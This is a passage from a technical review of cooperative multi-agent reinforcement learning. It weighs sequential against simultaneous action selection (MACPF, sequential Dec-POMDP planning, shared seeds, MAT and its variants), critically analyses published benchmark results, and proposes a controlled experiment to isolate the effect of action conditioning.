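SeqComm did better each time, though in the last task the standard deviations were about as large as the gap.

Ding and colleagues also prove monotonic improvement in any execution order if each agent updates while the others' policies stay fixed. Their implementation does not meet this condition because its agents share weights, so one update changes every agent's policy.

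### MACPF: dependence in training, independence in action

If sequential choice mainly helps the team to learn, the agents could use it during training and drop it afterwards. Wang, Ye and Lu (2022) do this in *More Centralized Training, Still Decentralized Execution*, with a method called multi-agent conditional policy factorization (MACPF). Each agent has an independent policy and a correction that depends on the earlier agents' actions:

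$$\pi_i^{\text{dep}}(a_i \mid s, a_{1:i-1}) = \text{softmax}\big(\ell_i(a_i \mid s) + b_i(a_i \mid s, a_{1:i-1})\big).$$

The scores $\ell_i$ alone define the independent policy, and $b_i$ is the correction. During training, the agents act with the correction and store their experience. MACPF then trains two sets of policies and value estimates on the same batches, one with corrections and one without. At execution, the agents use only the independent policies.

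Deleting the correction works only if the independent policies have learned to settle on one solution themselves. Suppose two agents must choose the same action, and agent 2's independent scores are equal. A correction of +2 for matching agent 1 and −2 for not matching makes agent 2 match 98% of the time. Without the correction, it matches only half the time.

Wang, Ye and Lu prove that, with full observation, every dependent joint policy has an independent counterpart with the same value in every state. The theorem does not show that training will find this counterpart, so the evidence for that is experimental. In a game with four actions per agent and two optimal joint actions, the dependent policy learned both, and the independent policies reached an optimum in all five runs. On four StarCraft maps, the two kinds of policy performed equally well throughout training. A version of MACPF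 that never learned the dependent policy did worse on all four maps, which suggests that the dependence helped during training even though the finished agents no longer used it.

When agents can't observe the full state, having them act without knowing their teammates' chosen actions can lower the return. In the locked-door example, the team would earn at most 6 instead of 8, however it was trained.

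### Planning in sequence for a team that acts simultaneously

A planner with a model of the task can also choose policies one agent at a time, in advance. *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (Peralez, Delage and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea for partially observed teams. The planner chooses a decision rule for each agent, which gives the agent's action for every private history it might have. The planner can base its choice of agent 2's rule on agent 1's rule, but not on the action agent 1 will take. The agents then carry out their rules simultaneously, without communicating.

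The number of rules grows extremely fast. With two actions and two possible observations, an agent has 16 possible histories after two steps. It therefore has $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ possible rules, and two agents have about 4.3 billion combinations. Peralez and colleagues start from the fact that a joint maximum can be taken one variable at a time:

$$\max_{d_1, \dots, d_n} Q(b, d_1, \dots, d_n) = \max_{d_1} \cdots \max_{d_n} Q(b, d_1, \dots, d_n).$$

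Here $d_i$ is agent $i$'s decision rule and $b$ is the occupancy state, the probability of each combination of hidden state and team history given the rules chosen so far.

This identity alone does not reduce the search, since the nested search still covers every combination. The saving is possible because the best achievable value is also the maximum of a set of linear functions of the occupancy state. For one such function, the planner can choose one agent's best action separately for each private history. In the example, the planner compares two actions for each of 16 histories instead of searching 65,536 rules.

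Choosing actions one agent at a time reduces the worst-case time for one planning update from double exponential to polynomial in the size of the occupancy state and the number of linear functions. The full problem remains hard because the occupancy state can itself grow exponentially. With $n$ agents, the plan also becomes $n$ times longer, so five agents acting over ten time steps require 50 successive choices.

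Peralez and colleagues tested the approach with oSARSA, a planning algorithm that keeps one linear function per decision. It sometimes accepts a worse plan to escape local optima, but less often as the search continues. Given unlimited time, it comes as close to the optimum as the user requires, whereas Bertsekas's policy iteration can stop at a poor agent-by-agent optimum. The table compares the sequential version with one that chooses all the agents' rules together. Each version had an hour on one processor core, and the values are the best of three runs.

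| Task | Agents | Time steps | Sequential planning | Simultaneous planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box pushing | 2 | 100 | 2,366.21 | 1,895.16 |
| Mars rovers | 2 | 100 | 255.18 | Out of time |
| Recycling | 5 | 10 | 133.84 | 133.84 |
| Recycling | 6 | 10 | 159.00 | Out of time |
| Tiger | 5 | 2 | −4.00 | −4.00 |
| Tiger | 5 | 10 | 2.41 | Out of time |

Sequential planning matched or beat simultaneous planning in every case tested. They often found equally good plans on the easier two-agent tasks, but sequential planning's advantage grew with longer tasks and larger teams. However, the method needs an exact model, and these tasks are tiny compared with StarCraft.

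### Shared randomness

Agents that act independently can correlate their choices through a shared random signal, and they can get one from a common random seed without exchanging messages. In the XOR game, two agents must choose different actions. Before playing, each loads the same seed into the same random number generator, so both draw the same bit at every step.

| Shared bit | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Reward | Probability |
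|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Action 1 | Action 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | Action 2 | Action 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

The team plays both solutions equally often and never fails, like an auto-regressive pair. The same method works for larger teams. In the permutation game, where all agents must choose different actions, they can use the seed to draw a random assignment of actions, and each agent takes the action assigned to it. Adding a shared random draw to the input of CMAT's decoder would also let its consensus vector represent mixtures.

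A seed contains no information about the environment. In the locked-door example, robots with a shared seed but no communication still earn at most 6, because their average reward over seed values cannot exceed the reward of the best single pair of policies. A seed can still help with exploration or against an adversary that does not know it.

Agents with a shared seed also cannot respond to one another's mistakes. If agent 1 in the XOR game takes the wrong action, agent 2 still follows the shared bit and the team fails. The agents must stay synchronised too, because if one skips a draw, their bits match only by chance and the team fails half the time from then on.

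Agents that share a random seed and all their observations can reproduce MAT's behaviour without a central controller or any messages about actions. Each agent runs a copy of the whole network, uses the seed to sample every agent's action, and carries out only its own. The copies produce the same joint action as long as their inputs and calculations match exactly. With the timings assumed earlier, eight agents would need 4 milliseconds to exchange observations, 1 for the encoder and 8 for the decoder. The total of 13 milliseconds meets the 20-millisecond deadline, whereas a chain of broadcasts would take 36. However, if an agent misses a single observation, its copy may sample different actions for the whole team, and it would then be choosing its own action to fit actions its partners aren't taking.

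## What the benchmark comparisons show

Acting in sequence takes extra time at every decision, so it has to improve the team's behaviour to be worth using. In published comparisons, sequential methods often score higher than simultaneous ones. But the methods nearly always differ in other ways too, and some of those differences matter more than the choice of scheme.

### What the test beds demand

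Sequential acting should help most when agents have to coordinate within a single time step. If agents can react to one another a step later, they have less need to see one another's current choices.

In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, each agent controls one unit in a battle against the game's built-in opponent. The agents' choices within a time step sometimes conflict. For example, if three marines fire at an enemy that one shot would kill, the team wastes two shots. But most coordination, such as concentrating fire on one target, lasts for many steps, so a marine can see which enemy is losing health and fire at it too.

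In Multi-Agent MuJoCo, the agents control the joints of one simulated robot. Their forces combine at every time step, so the agents have to coordinate within each step. However, agents that observe enough of the body can learn to apply compatible forces without seeing one another's current choices.

Google Research Football places a few players in short scenarios, such as a counterattack. A pass takes several steps, so teammates can respond while the ball is moving. In the robot warehouse, robots with a limited view fetch shelves and earn a reward only for a completed delivery. The main difficulty is finding a long series of correct actions, though two robots may also try to enter the same space at once.

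Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Complex Fully Cooperative Tasks* that StarCraft and football are poor tests of cooperation because they emphasise skills for countering an opponent. They prefer tasks like Level-Based Foraging, where agents search a grid for food and must collect it at the same time. Even there, agents that can see their partners can follow a simple rule of starting to collect when their partners are next to the food.

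None of these tasks rewards a team for randomising between solutions, which independent actors cannot do. Any benefit from sequential acting should therefore come from easier learning or from information that actions reveal.

### The 2022 results

Wen and colleagues compared MAT with its variant MAT-Dec and with MAPPO and HAPPO on 15 StarCraft maps. Only MAT's agents act in sequence. The table gives win rates (%) on six of the harder maps.

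| StarCraft map | MAT | MAT-Dec | MAPPO | HAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Marines against 6 | 90.6 | 83.1 | 88.2 | 73.8 |
| 25 Marines against 25 | 100.0 | 86.9 | 100.0 | 0.6 |
| 27 Marines against 30 | 100.0 | 95.3 | 93.1 | 0.0 |
| MMM2, a mixed team of ten | 93.8 | 91.2 | 81.8 | 0.3 |
| 6 Hydralisks against 8 Zealots | 98.8 | 93.8 | 88.4 | 0.0 |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots against 3 Stalkers and 6 Zealots | 96.5 | 85.3 | 84.3 | 82.8 |

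MAT came first or tied for first on all 15 maps and won every game on 11 of them. MAPPO also won every game on five of those 11, so those five maps could not show whether either method was better.

MAT led MAPPO by an average of 5.9 percentage points across the 15 maps. Almost a third of that lead came from one map, with three Stalkers and five Zealots on each side, where MAPPO won 72.5% of games with a standard deviation of 26.5. Fu and colleagues trained agents with a version of MAPPO, and these agents won 96.9% of games on the same map.

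Wen and colleagues ran the baselines themselves, using the settings from the original papers, and tuned MAT separately for each map. On three of the four hardest maps, their MAPPO scores are within a point of those that Yu and colleagues published. On the fourth, MMM2, their MAPPO won 81.8% of games, compared with the published 90.6%. MAT's lead on that map is 12 points over the first score but only about 3 over the second. Wen and colleagues also trained MAT on the Hydralisk map with 15 passes over each batch and a clip of 0.05, but MAPPO with five passes and a clip of 0.2. On the simulated robots, MAT's actor had a learning rate ten times as high as MAPPO's and HAPPO's. Such settings can affect results, as Takayama and Fujita found when they adjusted MAT's on HalfCheetah.

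### MAT-Dec as a control

MAT and MAPPO differ in nearly every part of the actor, as the next table shows.

| Method | Observations used when acting | Sees earlier agents' actions | Actor's weights | Actor's network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAT | All agents' | Yes | Shared | Transformer decoder |
| MAT-Dec | Own | No | One actor per agent | Feed-forward |
| MAPPO | Own | No | Shared | Recurrent on most maps |
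| HAPPO | Own | No | Separate | Recurrent on most maps |

MAT-Dec is the closest control because it keeps MAT's encoder as the critic. MAT beat it by 3.8 points on average, and the two tied on five maps. Wen and colleagues take this lead as evidence that the decoder is important. But removing the decoder takes away the other agents' observations as well as their actions. In Wan and colleagues' StarCraft ablation, losing shared observations hurt more than losing the decoder, which suggests that the observations could account for much of the gap.

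MAT-Dec also trains its critic differently. MAT squares each agent's value error and then averages the squares, while MAT-Dec averages the agents' estimates first and then squares the error:

$$L_{\text{MAT}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i^2, \qquad L_{\text{MAT-Dec}} = \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i\Big)^2,$$

where $\delta_i$ is the error in agent $i$'s estimate at one time step. If one agent's estimate is too high by 1 and another's is too low by 1, MAT's loss is 1 and MAT-Dec's is 0. MAT-Dec therefore has no incentive to correct errors that cancel out.

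MAT-Dec also replaces MAT's joint advantage with a local one for each agent, based on that agent's encoded observation, so errors that cancel in the critic's loss can still affect the actors. The 3.8-point difference reflects the combined effect of all these changes, some of which may have hurt MAT-Dec's performance for reasons unrelated to coordination.

### The effect of an identity number

A small change to the input can matter far more than MAT's lead over MAT-Dec. Fu and colleagues compared three versions of MAPPO in StarCraft, all with simultaneous actions. In the first, the agents shared one set of weights. In the second, the shared actor and critic also received the agent's identity number. In the third, each agent had its own actor and critic. The table gives median win rates (%) over six training runs.

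| StarCraft map | Shared weights | Shared weights with identity | Separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Marines against 6 | 35.3 | 89.1 | 44.4 |
| 10 Marines against 11 | 86.5 | 96.9 | 78.4 |
| MMM2 | 92.3 | 90.6 | 13.0 |
| 6 Hydralisks against 8 Zealots | 79.9 | 88.3 | 11.4 |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots against 3 Stalkers and 6 Zealots | 42.3 | 84.4 | 37.8 |

With five marines, the identity number raised the win rate by 53.8 points, about seven times MAT's lead over MAT-Dec on that map. The choice of baseline could therefore determine the conclusion, because MAT's 90.6% win rate is 55 points higher than that of the agents without identity numbers but only 1.5 points higher than that of the agents with them.

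The identity number made little difference on MMM2, perhaps because the units there already differ in type. On the last map, the version with identities had a large lead, but the lead is uncertain because that version's scores had a standard deviation of 34 points across six runs.

On that map, Fu and colleagues also report a median win rate of 96.8% for RODE, a value-decomposition method whose agents act simultaneously. This is about the same as MAT's 96.5%, although the two figures come from different experiments.

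### Why HAPPO does well with robots and badly with marines

Before MAT, HAPPO had the best published results on Multi-Agent MuJoCo, yet it won almost no games with 25 or 27 marines. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference to parameter sharing. Marines are interchangeable, so one shared network can learn from all 25 marines' experience, while each of HAPPO's 25 networks learns only from its own marine. In MuJoCo, a robot's foot and thigh do different jobs, so training one on the other's experience can hurt performance.

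Fu and colleagues' results support the first half of this explanation. Their agents with separate weights won only 13.0% of games on MMM2 and 11.4% on the Hydralisk map even without HAPPO's sequential updates, so separate weights alone can cause most of the collapse.

HAPPO's settings also put it at a disadvantage. In StarCraft, Wen and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.95 for HAPPO and 0.99 for the other three methods in the table. With these factors, a reward 50 steps away keeps 8% of its value for HAPPO and 61% for the others. The products of importance ratios in HAPPO's updates also become noisier as the team grows.

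HAPPO did well on only one of the four hardest maps, scoring 82.8% with three Stalkers and five Zealots. It trained for 20 million steps on that map, compared with 10 million on the other three, and the extra data may have helped its separate networks catch up.

The second half of the explanation needs qualifying, because MAT outperformed HAPPO on MuJoCo with one network for the whole robot. Body parts can therefore share weights if the network can tell them apart. HAPPO also doesn't always fail when agents are identical. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' tests with four identical warehouse robots, HAPPO averaged 24.1 on the smaller layout, compared with 17.1 for MAPPO.

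### Results from the robot warehouse

Mahjoub and colleagues tested Sable, which chooses agents' actions in sequence, like MAT, but also retains information from earlier time steps. In the first version of their paper, from 2024, they trained each method ten times on each task for 20 million steps, with all the baselines in one software library. Sable came first on 34 of 45 tasks. The table shows average returns on four warehouse tasks.

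| Warehouse task | Sable | MAT | MAPPO | IPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two robots | 17.68 | 12.67 | 7.80 | 4.19 |
| Two robots, hard | 13.67 | 9.40 | 11.40 | 4.99 |
| Four robots | 32.81 | 25.69 | 17.36 | 10.47 |
| Four robots, hard | 23.12 | 14.17 | 15.71 | 6.53 |

MAPPO had a higher average than MAT on both hard tasks, although its agents act simultaneously. The difference could be due to chance. With four robots, MAT's 95% confidence interval (7.18 to 21.05) contained all of MAPPO's (15.08 to 16.35). On the two easier tasks, MAT was clearly ahead.

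Memory is a more likely reason for Sable's lead over MAT than its replacement of attention, since a warehouse robot that sees only its surroundings benefits from remembering where it has been. Replacing attention is unlikely to explain the lead because Daniel and colleagues replaced MAT's attention with Mamba and got about the same performance. Acting in sequence cannot explain it, since both methods do that. Sable also shuffles the agents' order during training.

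Papadopoulos and colleagues ran an independent benchmark of 11 methods. It includes MAPPO, HAPPO and MAT-Dec but not MAT, so it does not compare acting in sequence with acting simultaneously. They trained each method five times, using default settings or those its developers recommended, without extensive tuning. The table gives average returns, where higher is better.

| Task | MAPPO | HAPPO | MAT-Dec |
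|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse, two robots, hard | 2.91 | 1.46 | 6.00 |
| Warehouse, four robots, hard | 17.1 | 24.07 | 27.85 |
| Larger warehouse, four robots, hard | 4.14 | 9.69 | 0.00 |
| Foraging, seven agents on a 30 by 30 grid | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Overcooked, cramped kitchen | 280 | 0 | 0 |
| Cooperative Pong | 13.2 | 25.6 | 200.0 |

In all three methods the agents act simultaneously, yet each method ranks first on some tasks and does badly on others. A similar gap between a sequential and a simultaneous method would therefore be weak evidence about the schemes.

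The results also depend on who runs the experiment. With two robots on the hard task, MAPPO averaged 2.91 in tests by Papadopoulos and colleagues and 11.40 in tests by Mahjoub and colleagues, even though the first group trained it for twice as many steps. With four robots, the two groups' averages were close, at 17.1 and 15.7. The groups used different software, and different settings may also have contributed to the gap with two robots.

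Papadopoulos and colleagues trained every method for the same number of time steps on each task, but computing times differed. On the warehouse tasks, MAPPO averaged about 12 hours, MAT-Dec 20 and HAPPO 25. A researcher with a fixed computing budget could have trained MAPPO for longer or tried more settings for it.

### Recent results in favour of acting simultaneously

*Bridging MARL to SARL* reports that CMAT, whose agents share their observations and then act simultaneously, outperformed MAT, PMAT, HAPPO and MAPPO on most of nine StarCraft, MuJoCo and football tasks. After fine-tuning, CMAT came first on all nine, but the fine-tuned versions had extra training because they started from a trained CMAT.

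Zhao, Gao and Li trained each method five times and ran the baselines themselves, mostly with MAT's published settings. Their computer could run only eight simulations in parallel, compared with 32 in Wen and colleagues' StarCraft experiments. If the episode length stayed the same, each update used 800 time steps of data instead of 3,200. This restriction applied to all the methods but may not have affected them equally. Zhao, Gao and Li acknowledge that some scores differ from those in the original papers.

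CMAT's results suggest that agents with shared observations can do well without seeing one another's actions. But CMAT also differs from MAT in its critic, its importance ratio and its use of agent positions, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of removing the actions.

A newer benchmark, *Cooperating with Future Collaborators* (2026), compares Sable with methods based on MAPPO, IPPO and HAPPO in tasks where agents participate at different times. It changes only how Sable connects to the environment, so the comparison tests complete systems under new conditions, including Sable's network and memory.

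### Adding actions to HAPPO

The most direct evidence on action conditioning comes from a small experiment by Fu and colleagues. Their method, HAPPO-AR, modifies HAPPO so that each agent's policy also takes in the actions of earlier agents, with agents acting and updating in the same order. They tested it in football, where the agents already observe the full state, so the earlier agents' actions were the only new information.

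The table gives median win rates (%) over six training runs and the change in percentage points.

| Football scenario | HAPPO | HAPPO-AR | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three attackers against one defender | 95.1 | 94.9 | −0.2 |
| Counterattack, easy | 54.1 | 60.5 | +6.4 |
| Counterattack, hard | 29.2 | 16.7 | −12.5 |
| Corner | 35.4 | 39.1 | +3.7 |
| Pass and shoot | 93.5 | 95.0 | +1.5 |
| Run, pass and shoot | 98.7 | 97.7 | −1.0 |

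Averaged over the six scenarios, HAPPO won 67.7% of games and HAPPO-AR 67.3%. Fu and colleagues conclude that HAPPO-AR did better or about as well in five of the six, and suggest that the added actions can improve performance. The averages show no improvement, but the results vary too much to rule one out. In the corner and counterattack scenarios, standard deviations ranged from about 36 to 44 points. With a standard deviation of 40 points and six runs per method, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 23 points.

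Seeing earlier actions changed how the team played. With three attackers, HAPPO-AR passed the ball among all of them, as Fu and colleagues' other auto-regressive players did, but it won no more often than HAPPO, which used a simple pass and shot.

### A test that would isolate action conditioning

A cleaner experiment would train two versions of MAT that differ only in whether the decoder can use earlier agents' actions. Both would have the same encoder, critic, joint advantage and number of weights, and both would use all the agents' observations. The only difference would be the joint policy:

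$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i(a_i \mid o, a_{1:i-1}) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \prod_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i(a_i \mid o).$$

Even if the attention mask blocked every other position, agent 3 would still receive agent 2's action, because the decoder's input is shifted by one place and puts that action in agent 3's own position. The experimenter would also have to replace the actions in the input with the start symbol, while keeping each agent's position so that the network could still tell the agents apart.

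Testing two more versions, in which agents use only their own observations when acting, would separate the effect of sharing actions from the effect of sharing observations.

| | Earlier actions hidden | Earlier actions visible |
|---|---|---|
| Own observations | Independent actors, as in MAT-Dec | Agents share actions only, as in Fu and colleagues' policy |
| All agents' observations | MAT without earlier actions | MAT |

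Comparing the two versions in each row would measure the effect of seeing earlier actions, and comparing the two in each column would measure the effect of sharing observations. All four versions would keep the same critic, so that the comparison avoids MAT-Dec's changes to the loss and the advantage.

Each version should be tuned with the same number of trial settings, because the best clip or learning rate may differ between versions. The final scores should come from new training runs not used for tuning. If scores have a standard deviation of 5 points between runs, about 16 runs per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference at the 5% significance level. With a standard deviation of 20 points, close to MAPPO's on the last map in Wen and colleagues' table, it would take about 250 runs per version.

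The tasks should include some in which seeing earlier actions is known to matter, such as the locked-door problem with unshared observations. If the experiment found no benefit on those tasks, a null result in StarCraft would be only weak evidence that sequential acting doesn't help there. Learning curves matter as well as final scores, because sequential acting may help a team learn faster without improving its final performance.

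A simpler check uses a trained MAT policy. The experimenter could replace an earlier agent's action in the decoder's input with another plausible one, keep the observations fixed, and measure how much the later agents' action probabilities change. If they hardly change, the later agents make little use of the earlier actions they wait for.
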